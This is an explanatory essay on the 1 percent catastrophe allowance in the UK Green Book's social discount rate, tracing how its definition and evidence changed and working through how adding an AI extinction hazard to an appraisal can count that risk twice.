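# The catastrophe allowance in the UK Green Book discount rate and the appraisal of AI catastrophe risk

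## The Green Book discount rate and its four numbers

*The Green Book* (HM Treasury, 2013, last revised October 2026) is the UK government's guidance on appraisal, which means assessing the costs, benefits and risks of different ways to reach an objective. Ministers set the objectives. Government departments and arm's length bodies must follow the guidance when they develop proposals that involve significant public spending, and officials should use the same methods to assess the impact of regulations. The devolved governments in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have adopted it, and many English local authorities require it. Officials would therefore appraise a large public programme of AI safety research, or a law to license the companies that build the most capable AI systems, with the same methods they use for a bypass or a hospital.

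Discounting is part of that arithmetic. Public projects tend to cost money early and pay off late, and an appraiser needs some way to set a pound spent now against a pound gained decades from now. The discount rate is the yearly percentage by which a future cost or benefit shrinks when the appraiser converts it into a value today. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the supplementary guidance of February 2026, sets the rate at 3.5 percent for the first 30 years and turns it into a discount factor for each year t:

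discount factor = 1 / (1 + 0.035)^t

In year 30 the discount factor is 0.3563, so a benefit of £100 in that year is worth £35.63 today. Both amounts are in real terms because the appraiser removes general inflation before discounting.

Small changes in the discount rate can reverse a decision. Suppose a flood barrier costs £40 million now and prevents £100 million of damage in year 30. At 3.5 percent, the benefit is worth £35.6 million today, which is less than the cost. At 3 percent, the headline rate since the October 2026 Budget according to the University of York (2026), it is worth £41.2 million, and the barrier is worth building. The 3.5 percent rate had been used for public decisions since 2003, as York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift* notes. It includes an explicit 1 percent allowance for catastrophe, which makes the rate awkward to use on AI catastrophe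 risk, the chance that advanced AI systems cause human extinction or a disaster on a comparable scale.

### What each number claims

The Green Book's formal name for its discount rate is the social time preference rate. Before 2003 the Treasury took its rate from the return that money would have earned in the private sector. Since then, as HM Treasury's *Review of discounting in the Green Book* (2025) recounts, it has built the rate from judgements about how much society should value consumption at different dates. The formula has four parameters:

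r = δ + L + μg = 0.5 + 1.0 + (1.0 × 2.0) = 3.5 percent

Pure time preference, δ (delta), is a value judgement, so data cannot prove a choice of δ wrong. It gives future wellbeing less weight only because it comes later, even if the people who enjoy it are no richer than people today and are certain to exist. HM Treasury describes it as society's impatience and sets it at 0.5 percent, the midpoint of the 0 to 1 percent range that the economists Freeman, Groom and Spackman found plausible in a 2018 report for the Treasury. Someone who thinks that all generations count equally would set δ at zero.

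The wealth effect, μg, discounts future benefits on the reasoning that future people will be richer and so will gain less from a given benefit. The forecast yearly growth in consumption per person is g. At 2 percent a year, the average person in year 30 consumes about 81 percent more than the average person now. The elasticity of marginal utility, μ (mu), expresses a view about how fast an extra pound becomes less useful as people grow richer. If μ is 1, a person who consumes twice as much gets half as much wellbeing from the extra pound.

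Both figures are uncertain. For μ, HM Treasury cites an estimate of 1.3 by Layard, Mayraz and Nickell from 2008 and one of 1.5 by Groom and Maddison from 2018. Using 1.5 would raise the discount rate to 4.5 percent. For growth, the guidance reports an average of 2.2 percent a year between 1949 and 2016 but only 1.7 percent between 1996 and 2016. Changing only the growth figure to 1.7 percent would lower the discount rate to 3.2 percent.

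The remaining number, L, is the catastrophe allowance. The Treasury defines it as an allowance for unpredictable risks "not normally included in appraisal", such as disruption from natural disasters not directly connected with the project. If a shock may destroy a reservoir, or the society that drinks from it, water in year 30 is worth less today than it would be if its arrival were certain. According to the Treasury, a high value of L means that society should consume relatively more in the near term because bad shocks may lie ahead.

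The February guidance calls L's 1 percent an assumed value for "the probability of catastrophic risk", but the same paragraph also includes a small premium for systemic risk in that number. The costs and benefits of most public projects tend to rise and fall with national income. A new rail line, for example, carries more passengers in a boom than in a slump, so it delivers least when people are poorest and would value an extra pound most. That makes the line somewhat less valuable than its average benefit suggests, and a higher discount rate is one way to account for this. The guidance does not divide the 1 percent between the chance of catastrophe and the premium.

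The Treasury also offers little evidence for L. It lists published estimates or historical averages for δ, μ and g and picks a value from among them, but it lists none for L. The terms of reference for the independent review that the Treasury commissioned in December 2025 treat L separately from the other parameters. The reviewers had to assess whether the current estimates of the others remain broadly valid, and whether L still accounts correctly for catastrophic and systemic risk at all. Freeman and Groom (2026) delivered the review, *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, in June 2026.

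HM Treasury warns in the guidance that the standard rate may not suit overseas aid, because long-term growth and the probability of catastrophe can differ significantly between countries. This implies that L is a figure for the United Kingdom rather than for humanity as a whole, although an AI catastrophe on the scale of extinction would affect every country.

Over 30 years, pure time preference alone would reduce £100 to about £86, the catastrophe allowance (L) to about £74, and the wealth effect to about £55. Multiplying the three reductions together gives roughly £35, close to the official figure. The small gap comes from adding the yearly percentages instead of compounding them separately. L is the second-largest influence on the value of anything that happens in year 30, with twice the weight of pure time preference, which attracts most of the moral criticism.

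### Long horizons, health and the test without pure time preference

Catastrophe risks often extend more than 30 years ahead, and the discount rate falls after year 30. The Treasury uses 3.0 percent for years 31 to 75 and 2.5 percent for years 76 to 125 because the future values of the parameters are uncertain. A small example shows why uncertainty lowers the rate. Suppose the right rate is either 2 percent or 5 percent, with even odds, so the average is 3.5 percent. A benefit of £100 in year 100 is worth £13.80 today at the lower rate and 76 pence at the higher one. The average is £7.28, which corresponds to a single rate of about 2.65 percent. Over a long enough period, the low-rate case supplies nearly all of the expected present value, and the equivalent single rate approaches 2 percent.

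Even so, the distant future gets little weight. A benefit of £100 in year 125 has a present value of about £2.74. Since 2018 the Treasury has limited present-value calculations to 125 years, so later benefits are not counted.

The Treasury discounts effects on health and life at a lower rate, 1.5 percent. It leaves out the wealth effect because an extra year of life does not lose value as people get richer, though an extra pound may. At this rate, a health benefit valued at £100 in year 30 is worth £63.98 today, and one in year 125 about £21. There is some debate about whether to discount health at all. In the York Health Economics Consortium's discussion, director Hayden Holmes points out that people cannot trade, save or bank health as they can money, but adds that they do trade off better and worse years of health against each other when asked to choose.

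For any appraisal covering more than 50 years, the Treasury asks for a second calculation with δ set to zero. The reason comes from the Stern Review, Nicholas Stern's 2006 report to the UK government on the economics of climate change. In HM Treasury's summary, Stern concluded that pure time preference was not ethically defensible in cost-benefit calculations involving significant and irreversible transfers of wealth from the future to the present. The appraiser calculates present values at both the standard and the reduced rates and explains the difference, which is an estimate of how much of that transfer comes from pure time preference alone. The present value of £100 in year 125 is £2.74 at the standard rates and £4.55 at the reduced rates.

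The first three rows of the table below show the Treasury's published rates, in percent a year. The last row is calculated from them by subtraction.

| | Years 0–30 | Years 31–75 | Years 76–125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rate | 3.50 | 3.00 | 2.50 |
| Health rate | 1.50 | 1.286 | 1.071 |
| Standard rate with δ = 0 | 3.00 | 2.57 | 2.14 |
| Implied catastrophe allowance, L | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

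In years 31 to 75, the standard rate is 0.43 percentage points higher than the rate with δ = 0, so δ is 0.43 percent. The health rate is the sum of δ and L, so subtracting 0.43 from 1.286 leaves about 0.86 percent for L. The allowance therefore shrinks as the horizon lengthens. The Treasury has scaled down every part of the rate by the same proportion, and it gives no sign of believing that catastrophes will become rarer.

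L remains in both special cases. It makes up 1.0 percentage point of the 1.5 percent rate for health and life, so when an appraiser values lives saved in the future, two thirds of the discounting comes from the catastrophe allowance. In the test with δ set to zero, L is a third of the 3 percent rate that applies in the first 30 years. If L is a probability, there is a good case for keeping it, because a person who refuses to value future generations less may still accept that they might not exist. But the guidance contains no matching test with L removed, so an official following the standard procedure would not see how far the result depends on it.

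### From a hazard to a discount rate

L and an estimate of AI risk can be compared only if they are in the same units. L is a percentage per year, while forecasts usually give the chance of catastrophe over a whole period, such as "10 percent within 50 years".

The hazard, h, is the chance per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. The survival probability, S(T), is the chance that no such catastrophe has happened by year T. Society gets through one year with probability 1 − h and through T years with probability (1 − h) multiplied by itself T times. For a small and constant hazard that is very nearly

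S(T) = exp(−hT)

and turning the formula round gives the hazard from the survival probability:

h = −ln S(T) / T

A hypothetical forecast of a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within 50 years gives a survival probability S(50) of 0.90. Its natural logarithm is −0.105, and dividing 0.105 by 50 gives 0.0021, a hazard of 0.21 percent a year. If the danger is concentrated in a few of those years, the formula still gives the average hazard over the period, but not the risk in any particular year.

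The route from here to a discount rate is short. Suppose that a project yields a benefit B in year T, and that a catastrophe before then would wipe the benefit out. The expected benefit is B × exp(−hT), because B arrives only if society has survived. Now discount that expected benefit at the rate that covers everything except catastrophe, δ + μg. In continuous time the present value is

B × exp(−hT) × exp(−(δ + μg)T) = B × exp(−(δ + μg + h)T)

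Multiplying a benefit by the probability of surviving to enjoy it has the same effect as adding the hazard to the discount rate, because the hazard joins the other terms in the exponent. To the extent that L is a probability of catastrophe, it is a hazard that the Treasury has already added. On this reading, an L of 1 percent implies a survival probability of exp(−0.3), or 74 percent, over 30 years, which gives the £74 in the earlier breakdown.

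This equivalence holds only if the catastrophe destroys the whole benefit and the project leaves the hazard unchanged. A flood barrier comes close enough to meeting both conditions, because nobody would need it after extinction and building it doesn't change the chance of extinction from AI. Suppose an official accounts for AI risk by multiplying the barrier's benefits by the survival probability for an annual risk of 0.21 percent, then discounts the result at 3.5 percent. This may count the same risk twice, because the 3.5 percent rate already includes L.

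Or suppose the proposal is a programme to lower h by making AI catastrophe less likely. The official must still use the same L whether the programme succeeds or fails. Can the allowance then hide the benefit of reducing the risk?

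## What the 1 percent catastrophe allowance was meant to cover

The answer depends first on whether the allowance covers AI catastrophe. HM Treasury rewrote the definition of L twice between 2003 and February 2026 but kept its value at 1 percent. Most of the estimates behind that value measure how often individual people die, which none of the definitions mentions.

### How the definition changed

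In the discount rate annex of its 2003 Green Book (announced in Boateng 2003), HM Treasury defined catastrophe risk as the likelihood of an event so devastating that it eliminates all returns from policies, programmes or projects, or at least alters them "radically and unpredictably". Its examples were natural disasters, major wars and technological advances that make a project obsolete early.

These are very different events. A war that destroys the country wipes out the returns on everything the government has built, while a technical advance that makes a new telephone exchange obsolete affects only the returns on that exchange and probably leaves its customers better off.

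Five years later the Treasury explained why its allowance was ten times the 0.1 percent a year that the Stern Review used for the chance of human extinction. Lowe (2008) wrote in the Treasury's supplementary guidance, *Intergenerational wealth transfers and social discounting*, that L covers more than extinction. It also allows for unforeseen changes in political priorities and for wider changes in the economy, society and technology, as long as they are "not part of endogenous risk assessment", meaning that the appraiser has not already assessed them. On this account, L would cover the chance that a future government stops supporting a half-built railway.

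The 2018 edition turned that proviso into the definition. L became an allowance for unpredictable risks "not normally included in appraisal", which the Treasury called catastrophic and systemic risk. The Treasury kept obsolescence and natural disasters as examples but dropped major wars. It also added the small premium for benefits that rise and fall with national income. From 2018 a risk qualified for L because appraisers usually leave it out, rather than because of how much damage it did, which had been the test in 2003.

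In the February 2026 guidance, HM Treasury dropped obsolescence, leaving natural disasters as the only example. In 2018 it had treated catastrophic and systemic risk as separate, but the 2026 guidance uses "systemic" first as another name for catastrophic risk and then, a few paragraphs later, for the premium alone. The guidance does not explain either change.

Readers have disagreed about what L means. The consultancy Oxera's review of the discount rate, *A formula for success* (2020), describes L as unforeseeable factors that could reduce or eliminate a project's benefits. In an earlier think-piece, Freeman and Groom complained that the 2018 wording combines the possible end of society, catastrophic falls in consumption, and the failure of individual projects.

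### Where the 1 percent came from

The 2003 edition supports L with a footnote that cites four estimates. They come from a 1987 article by Kula on discount rates for public projects, a 1992 report by Newbery for the Forestry Commission, a 1995 working paper by Pearce and Ulph on a discount rate for the United Kingdom, and Oxera's *A Social Time Preference Rate for Use in Long-Term Discounting* (2002), a report for three government departments.

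| Estimate | L, percent a year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Kula, 1987 | 1.2 | Average death rate of individuals, 1.18 percent for 1975 |
| Newbery, 1992 | 1.0 | Perceived risk of the end of mankind in 100 years |
| Pearce and Ulph, 1995 | 1.2 | Death rate of individuals |
| Oxera, 2002 | 1.1, falling to 1.0 | UK deaths divided by UK population |

Only Newbery's figure concerns a catastrophe. Kula reasoned that each person discounts future wellbeing by the probability of not being alive to enjoy it, so the government should base its discount on the average death rate. Pearce and Ulph reported Newbery's figure as a risk to mankind, but they also observed that dividing UK deaths by the UK population gives a similar number. The similarity is a coincidence, because Newbery's figure is a guess at the risk of human extinction, while the other is the share of the UK population that dies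 in an ordinary year.

Oxera, in its report, mixes extinction risk and individual death rates most plainly. It calls L the rate of change in "life chances" and agrees with Pearce and Ulph that the term should concern whole generations rather than ageing individuals. It answers philosophers who want a discount rate of zero by arguing that some discounting is reasonable because society faces some risk of dying out. But it takes its value for L from an Office for National Statistics table of death rates, which gives 1.11 percent for 1991, 1.02 percent for 2000 and a projected 1.00 percent for 2021. Those rates don't measure the risk that a generation, or the species, will come to an end.

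It is unclear whether the four estimates determined the number. Oxera's report, dated 17 December 2002, a month before Boateng's announcement, took the 3.5 percent in the Treasury's draft as its starting point. Its comparison of parameter values lists a single combined range for δ and L from that draft, 1.3 to 1.5 percent, based on 1977 work by the economist Scott. The published Green Book also puts their total at around 1.5 percent and cites Scott, who had derived his figure from British savers' long-term returns. Subtracting 0.5 percent for pure time preference leaves 1 percent for L. The Treasury may have reached the allowance partly by this subtraction and found the four estimates reassuringly close.

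The same difficulty affects later evidence on pure time preference. Oxera pointed out in 2020 that a survey of experts had not asked about δ and L separately, so some experts may have given a single figure covering both.

### Why a death rate is the wrong measure

Kula's approach has some merit, because cost-benefit analysis usually takes people's own preferences as its guide, and people who may be dead in 30 years have a reason to care less about a benefit that arrives then. Freeman and Groom accept in their 2026 review that mortality can explain private choices of this kind. They reject it as a basis for public choices, because when one person dies before a benefit arrives, somebody else is usually alive to receive it. Pearce and Ulph had raised the same doubt in 1995, in one of the papers the Treasury cited for its figure.

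The review illustrates the problem with two imaginary societies. Both have constant populations, and wellbeing per person is identical in every year. Everyone dies at 65 in one society and at 70 in the other, and a newborn immediately replaces each person who dies. A government that cares about wellbeing, whoever enjoys it, should value a future benefit equally in both.

A discount rate based on death rates would value the same benefit differently in the two societies. In the first, one person in 65 dies each year, or 1.54 percent of the population. In the second, it is one in 70, or 1.43 percent. If L is set at those rates and the rest of the discount rate is left out, £100 of benefit in year 30 would be worth about £63 today in the first society and £65 in the second. The same number of people benefit by the same amount in both societies. The figure is lower in the first only because more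 of today's population will have been replaced by then.

When a project changes people's risk of dying, Freeman and Groom would count the effect among its benefits, as longer lives or more years in good health. Also using a death rate for L can then count mortality twice. For a cancer screening programme, for example, the appraiser estimates how many extra years patients will live, which already takes account of their chance of dying from other causes. Discounting those years at the health rate, two thirds of which is L, would deduct for the same deaths again.

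A death rate of 1 percent is normal for a country in a year without a catastrophe, and births and migration replace the people who die. To the extent that L is a death rate, it therefore contains no allowance for AI catastrophe, nuclear war or a large asteroid impact.

### Obsolescence and the risk premium

Two other parts of L concern the project more than the society around it. The first is obsolescence, which Freeman and Groom would move from the discount rate to the estimate of expected benefits. The appraiser would describe a future in which the project is obsolete, give that future a probability, and average the benefits across the possible futures.

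Suppose a department is considering opening an office to process benefit claims by hand. The office would save £10 million in year 10, but there is a 30 percent chance that AI software will have made it redundant by then, in which case it would save nothing. The expected saving is therefore £7 million. An L of 1 percent would reduce the £10 million only to about £9 million, which is too small a reduction for the office. The same reduction would be too large for a reservoir, which software is unlikely to replace.

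AI can ruin a project like the office without causing a catastrophe. If the software works, claimants still receive their money, and the government has found a cheaper way to pay them. The loss falls on projects that do what the software can do, and an appraiser can estimate it for each project. An AI catastrophe on the scale of extinction would end the benefits of the office, the software and the reservoir together, because nobody would be left to use them. The technological advances in the 2003 and 2018 definitions are explicitly those that lead to obsolescence, so they are not evidence that the Treasury had allowed for dangerous AI.

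The second ingredient is the systematic risk premium. Freeman and Groom work out how large it could be for a project with expected net benefits of £100 million in year 10 and a 95 percent range of £50 million to £150 million. That range implies a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 25 percent. They take the standard deviation of yearly consumption growth to be 2.8 percent and use the Treasury's own value of 1 for μ. Even if the benefits moved in perfect step with consumption, the premium would be no more than

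1 × 0.25 × 0.028 / √10 = 0.22 percent a year

This fits the Treasury's description of the premium as small, and it leaves at least 0.78 percentage points of the 1 percent for something else. The premium also creates a problem in health appraisals, because the health rate excludes the wealth effect but keeps L, which includes a premium that exists only because benefits move with income.

Other methods give a larger premium, and Freeman and Groom had already justified the whole 1 percent as a risk premium in *Discounting for Environmental Accounts* (2016). They judged the "catastrophe" adjustment appropriate, "while justified on different grounds", because they thought that natural assets such as forests called for a small risk premium of about 1 percent. *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review* also treats the 1 percent for standard projects as a risk premium, so the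 figure can be justified without appealing to catastrophe risk.

The reviewers' 2026 survey found little agreement about what L should be. The median among 60 respondents from outside government was 0.85 percent. One expert who favoured the Treasury's general approach wanted 2 percent. Another respondent compared L with the reward investors receive for market risk and concluded that it should be at least 6 percent. The median among eight government respondents was 0.01 percent, although the reviewers suspect that some people typed 0.01 when they meant 1 percent. Some of this disagreement is about the size of a risk, but some arises because respondents interpreted L differently, either as a market premium or as the chance of a disaster.

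### The 1 percent as a chance of extinction

The last component of the allowance is the end of society itself. Some readers will take the whole 1 percent to mean this, and the February 2026 guidance makes this reading more likely by describing the figure as a probability. The earlier formula gives the survival probability that these readers would have to accept.

| | Hazard, percent a year | Chance within 30 years | Chance within 100 years |
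|---|---|---|---|
| L at 1 percent (Newbery) | 1.0 | 26% | 63% |
| Rees | 0.7 | 19% | 50% |
| Stern | 0.1 | 3% | 9.5% |

At 1 percent a year, humanity would have an even chance of lasting another 69 years. The Treasury's lower rates for distant years reduce the risk only slightly. If L falls to 0.86 percent after year 30 and 0.71 percent after year 75, as the published rates imply, the chance of extinction within a century is still about 58 percent.

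The Treasury's figure of 1 percent a year is higher than the one implied by Martin Rees, the former Astronomer Royal, who is well known for his pessimism on this subject. Rees wrote in 2003 that the odds were no better than fifty-fifty that present civilisation would survive the century "without a serious setback". Even odds over a century are equivalent to a hazard of about 0.7 percent a year. But a serious setback could be a nuclear war or a pandemic that leaves billions of people alive, so his figure for outright extinction must be lower still, and further below the Treasury's.

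Stern's figure is no better supported. Lowe explains that 0.1 percent was the smallest value above zero to one decimal place, and that Stern considered it generous. One respondent to the 2026 survey thought it seemed "pulled out of thin air". All three figures are judgements, and the largest is ten times the smallest. Before any other discounting, a benefit of £100 in year 100 would be worth about £90 today at Stern's hazard rate and £37 at Newbery's.

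The Treasury's best defence is the one Lowe gave in 2008, that L covered cancelled programmes, changes in technology and much else, and was never meant to be a forecast of extinction. A broad allowance can reasonably be larger than a narrow one. But this defence has weakened as items have been removed from the list. Without obsolescence, and with a premium that the Treasury itself calls small, most of the 1 percent has to come from natural disasters and whatever other catastrophes the Treasury has in mind. Freeman and Groom conclude that the probability of extinction is too uncertain to set any part of the standard rate, and that 1 percent is in any case a rather high estimate of it.

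### Whether AI was ever in the allowance

The wording of all three definitions covers AI catastrophe. An AI system that caused human extinction would eliminate all returns from policies, programmes and projects, as the 2003 definition requires. AI catastrophe is also a risk that appraisals do not normally include, which is enough under the 2018 and 2026 definitions.

The 1 percent allowance is very unlikely to include the right amount for AI. Three of the four estimates count ordinary deaths. Newbery's covers the end of mankind from any cause, so in principle it includes AI, but it is a perception of risk reported in 1992 and can't reflect anything learned about AI since. The Treasury then kept L at 1 percent for more than two decades, while both the technology and expert opinion about its dangers changed.

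A government presentation, *Actuarial reflections on the Green Book*, raises a similar doubt about climate change. It warns that the implications of climate change "may not yet be factored in" to processes and assumptions, then examines the discount rate and its 1 percent for catastrophic risk. Government economists have given climate change far more attention than AI catastrophe, so if the assumptions may not cover climate change, there is little reason to think they cover AI.

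If L stands in for risks that an appraisal leaves out, then a risk that the appraiser includes should come out of L, although the Treasury has not spelled this out. Otherwise the appraisal counts that risk twice. Lowe's wording supports this reading, because he excluded anything that the appraiser has assessed within the appraisal. The current guidance also supports it, since its example is natural disasters "not directly connected to the appraisal". The chance of AI catastrophe is directly connected to the appraisal of a programme to prevent one.

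Read literally, the word "normally" means that L covers the risks appraisers usually omit, even if a particular appraiser has included them. AI catastrophe would then stay in L for an official who had modelled it in detail, since hardly anyone else does. This reading lets every department use the same rate, but it defeats the purpose of the allowance, which is to account for risks the appraisal leaves out.

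The guidance has no rule requiring officials to reduce L in these circumstances. In 2003 HM Treasury allowed appraisers to test how a different discount rate would affect their results if they explained why, so an official could have shown a second calculation with a lower L. The Treasury required a different standard rate only for overseas aid. The February 2026 guidance keeps that exception but adds none for risks that appraisers have already modelled.

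The nearest thing to a precedent is Lowe's treatment of the Stern Review. Stern's team covered a wide range of possible paths for economic growth by running a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with different assumptions drawn at random. Lowe observed that the extra risks in L were "largely irrelevant" to Stern's assessment, and that the simulation could also be said to allow for such variation. Lowe therefore came close to accepting that an appraiser who models risks directly needs a smaller L. However, the test that Lowe's guidance introduced removed only pure time preference and kept the 1 percent allowance.

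Even an official who accepted the principle would not know how much to subtract from L. The earlier hypothetical forecast gave a hazard of 0.21 percent a year, and subtracting that would reduce L from 1 percent to 0.79 percent. This is correct if the original 1 percent included 0.21 percent for AI. If it included nothing for AI, the official would be removing part of the allowance for some other risk, such as natural disasters. The Treasury has never published a breakdown of L that would show how much, if any, was for AI.

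## When adding AI risk to an appraisal counts it twice

The missing breakdown matters even for projects that have nothing to do with AI. An official appraising a reservoir, for example, might want to allow for the chance that an AI catastrophe leaves nobody to use the water. The quickest way is to add the AI hazard to the discount rate. This may correct the appraisal or make it worse, depending on how much of that hazard the 3.5 percent rate already includes.

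### How a chance of extinction becomes part of the rate

Economists first worked out the method for individuals. Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, studied a consumer who does not know how long they will live. Milevsky (2011), in *Yaari with Stochastic Mortality*, writes the model as a sum of the wellbeing from each year's consumption until death, with later years given less weight because the consumer is impatient. Since the date of death is unknown, the consumer chooses the plan with the highest expected total. In their 2026 review, Freeman and Groom apply Yaari's result to society as a whole, with extinction in place of death.

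To account for extinction, an appraiser can multiply the value each year's benefit would have if people survived to receive it by the survival probability, exp(−ht). With continuous compounding, this is the same as adding h to the discount rate, which becomes h + δ + μg. With yearly compounding, the sum is very slightly too low. If h is 0.4 percent and the other terms total 2.5 percent, the exact yearly rate is 2.91 percent rather than 2.9.

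A project that pays £1 billion a year for ever is worth £1 billion divided by the discount rate. Suppose society has no impatience and expects no growth, so the only discounting comes from a 0.4 percent annual hazard of catastrophe. The project is then worth £250 billion, or £1 billion for each of the 250 years that society can expect to last at that hazard.

Hazards from separate causes add up in the same way. If society faces a hazard of 1 percent a year from other catastrophes and 0.4 percent from AI, it must survive both, so its probability of surviving t years is exp(−0.01t) × exp(−0.004t), a total hazard of 1.4 percent a year. An appraiser who counts AI twice multiplies by exp(−0.004t) a second time. Over 100 years, this lowers the calculated chance of surviving AI from 67 percent to 45 percent.

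### When the shortcut works

Freeman and Groom accept the shortcut for a small background hazard that would remain whatever the policy under appraisal does. They point out that it works only because the hazard is constant and memoryless (the chance of catastrophe next year doesn't depend on how long we have already survived) and because the decision doesn't affect it. They also cite the economist Partha Dasgupta's observation that the method replaces uncertainty about whether future people will exist with a predictable stream of slightly smaller benefits. They would model the hazard directly when it changes over time, responds to policy or varies with consumption.

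Human mortality shows how much a changing hazard can matter. Milevsky gives the example of a 65-year-old whose hazard of death starts at about 0.8 percent a year. If it stayed there, the person would have a 75 percent chance of reaching 100. Because the hazard climbs steeply with age, the actual chance in his example is 5 percent. AI risk may not be constant either. If most of it falls in the next few decades, a constant average rate will discount benefits in those decades too little.

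The last requirement is that the hazard be unrelated to consumption. The shortcut multiplies the probability of survival by the value of a pound to the survivors, which is valid only if the two are independent. AI could link them, because the same systems might make people much richer and put them in danger.

Suppose there are two equally likely futures. In one, AI raises growth to 3 percent a year and brings an extinction risk of 0.8 percent a year. In the other, growth is 1 percent and AI poses no danger. Growth then averages 2 percent and the extinction risk 0.4 percent. With δ at 0.5 percent and μ at 1, a benefit of £100 in year 50 is worth about £29.40 today. An appraiser who averaged the survival probabilities and the wealth effects separately, then multiplied them, would get about £27, which is 8 percent too low. Extinction happens only in the future where people would have been richer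 and an extra pound would have mattered less, so it destroys less value than multiplying the separate averages implies.

### Why probability is not impatience

Pure time preference (δ) and the hazard (L) are easy to confuse because they enter the formula in the same way. In its February guidance, HM Treasury adds them together, labels the total of 1.5 percent "time preference", and describes it as "the preference for value now rather than later". That description fits δ, but L adjusts for the chance that no one will be alive to enjoy a benefit, which is not a preference about when the benefit should arrive. Freeman and Groom think combining the two gives the wrong impression, and they call the hazard "a probability of existence".

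In their 1992 essay *Against the Social Discount Rate*, the economist Tyler Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit separated two questions that people often confuse. The first is whether predictions about the distant future are less likely to be correct. The second is whether a correct prediction deserves less weight because it concerns the distant future. Cowen and Parfit thought that the answer to the first is often yes, but that this does not support answering yes to the second.

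One of their examples is deaths from escaped radiation. At a discount rate of 5 percent, one death next year counts for as much as about 125 deaths in 100 years' time. Suppose engineers predict a leak in year 100 that would kill 100 people, but give it only an even chance of happening because somebody may find a way to clean up the waste first. That uncertainty justifies counting the 100 deaths as 50, but not as less than one, as the 5 percent rate does.

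The distinction also affects what should change the rate. If new evidence lowered the estimated AI hazard from 0.4 percent to 0.1 percent, the part of the discount rate that represents it should fall by 0.3 percentage points, even if nobody's view of how much future people matter had changed. A change in that view would be a reason to alter δ.

One can reject impatience altogether and still discount for extinction. *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?* (Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern, 2018) defends the "extinction discounting rule", which weights each generation by its probability of existing and treats everyone who does exist equally. The paper responds to an argument that the economist Kenneth Arrow took from Tjalling Koopmans, who held that refusing to discount future generations leads to a logical inconsistency when the future has no end, because no satisfactory ranking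 of endless streams of wellbeing treats all generations alike.

Chichilnisky and colleagues avoid the inconsistency by assuming that the expected number of people who will ever live is finite, and that there are upper and lower limits on how well or badly a life can go. The chance of extinction can make the first assumption true if it outweighs population growth. The model of an individual in *On Uncertain Lifetimes* has the same structure and discounts future enjoyment only by the probability of being alive for it.

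Their rule counts total wellbeing, so it gives a larger generation more weight. Simply adding the hazard to the discount rate would miss this effect. If population grew by 1 percent a year and the hazard were 0.4 percent, the expected population would rise by about 0.6 percent a year, and later generations would count for more than earlier ones for as long as that continued. The Green Book works with consumption per person, so population growth does not offset the hazard in its discount rate.

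### The same 1 percent read three ways

Suppose a project pays £1 billion a year for as long as society survives and has no effect on AI risk. The Green Book lowers the discount rate over time and stops at 125 years, but this example uses a constant rate and no end date so that the present value can be found with one division. Assume, for illustration, that the risk of AI catastrophe is 0.4 percent a year, which gives a 33 percent chance of catastrophe within a century. Pure time preference and the wealth effect together come to 2.5 percent.

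The official could use the standard 3.5 percent rate, which gives the project a value of £28.6 billion, or add AI risk and use 3.9 percent, which gives £25.6 billion. The table shows how each choice performs under three interpretations of the allowance.

| What the 1 percent in L represents | Correct rate | Correct value | Error at 3.5 percent | Error at 3.9 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hazard that already includes AI | 3.5% | £28.6bn | None | 10% too low |
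| A hazard from other causes only | 3.9% | £25.6bn | 11% too high | None |
| Nothing that belongs in the rate | 2.9% | £34.5bn | 17% too low | 26% too low |

If L is a true hazard that includes AI, then 0.4 percentage points of it are for AI and the other 0.6 are for everything else. The standard rate is then right, and adding AI risk to the appraisal counts it twice. Double counting occurs only in this row of the table.

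If L is a true hazard from other causes, the official has to add the AI hazard, and an appraisal at the standard rate overstates the project's value. But this reading requires an extreme view of the world, because a total hazard of 1.4 percent a year implies a 75 percent chance of extinction within a century. L alone implies 63 percent. The 1 percent is more plausibly a systematic risk premium. A premium of that size would belong in the rate and would have nothing to do with extinction, so the official could add the AI hazard without counting any risk twice. The correct rate would again be 3.9 percent, but the chance of extinction within a century would be 33 percent.

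If nothing in L belongs in the rate, the official should replace the whole 1 percent with 0.4 percent for AI. The death rates behind most of the Treasury's estimates support this interpretation. The 26 percent error at 3.9 percent then comes entirely from L, not from double counting, because AI appears in that rate only once. An official who noticed that the value was too low and dropped the AI adjustment would be removing the one catastrophe term with a sound basis, and would still undervalue the project by 17 percent.

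These errors are large enough to change decisions. Suppose the project costs £27 billion. At 3.9 percent it fails, because its benefits are worth only £25.6 billion. Rejecting it is a mistake if L already includes AI, but correct if L covers only other causes. If nothing in L belongs in the rate, the rejection loses a project worth £7.5 billion more than it costs. The official's figures would be the same in all three cases.

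The errors are smaller over shorter periods. If L already includes AI risk, adding it again lowers the value of a £1 billion yearly benefit by about 2 percent when the benefit lasts ten years and by 5 percent when it lasts 30. Over the Green Book's maximum of 125 years, with the rates held constant, the error is almost the full 10 percent. An official can reasonably ignore the question when appraising a computer system that will last a decade, but not when appraising a reservoir or a nuclear waste store.

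### When L is a mixture

The 1 percent is probably a mixture of things that belong in the rate and things that do not. Let n be the part of L that belongs there for reasons other than AI, such as a risk premium or the chance of extinction from other causes. For the same project, in percent a year,

correct rate = 2.5 + n + 0.4

Adding AI risk to the standard rate gives 3.9 percent, which is correct only if n is 1, meaning that all of L is legitimate and none of it is for AI. Leaving the standard rate unchanged is correct only if n is 0.6. If n is below 0.6, the standard rate is already too high. If n is between 0.6 and 1, the correct rate lies between the standard rate and 3.9 percent, and it is closer to 3.9 percent when n is above 0.8.

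Figures that Freeman and Groom discuss give a rough value for n. Their upper limit for the premium on a typical project with benefits in year 10 was 0.22 percent a year. Stern's hazard for human extinction was 0.1 percent, and this example assumes that all of it comes from causes other than AI. Adding the two gives an n of about 0.32, so the correct rate is 3.22 percent and the project is worth £31.1 billion. The standard rate then undervalues the project by 8 percent, and adding AI risk to that rate undervalues it by 17 percent. On these numbers, the official should add AI risk, but only after taking about 0.68 percentage points out of L.

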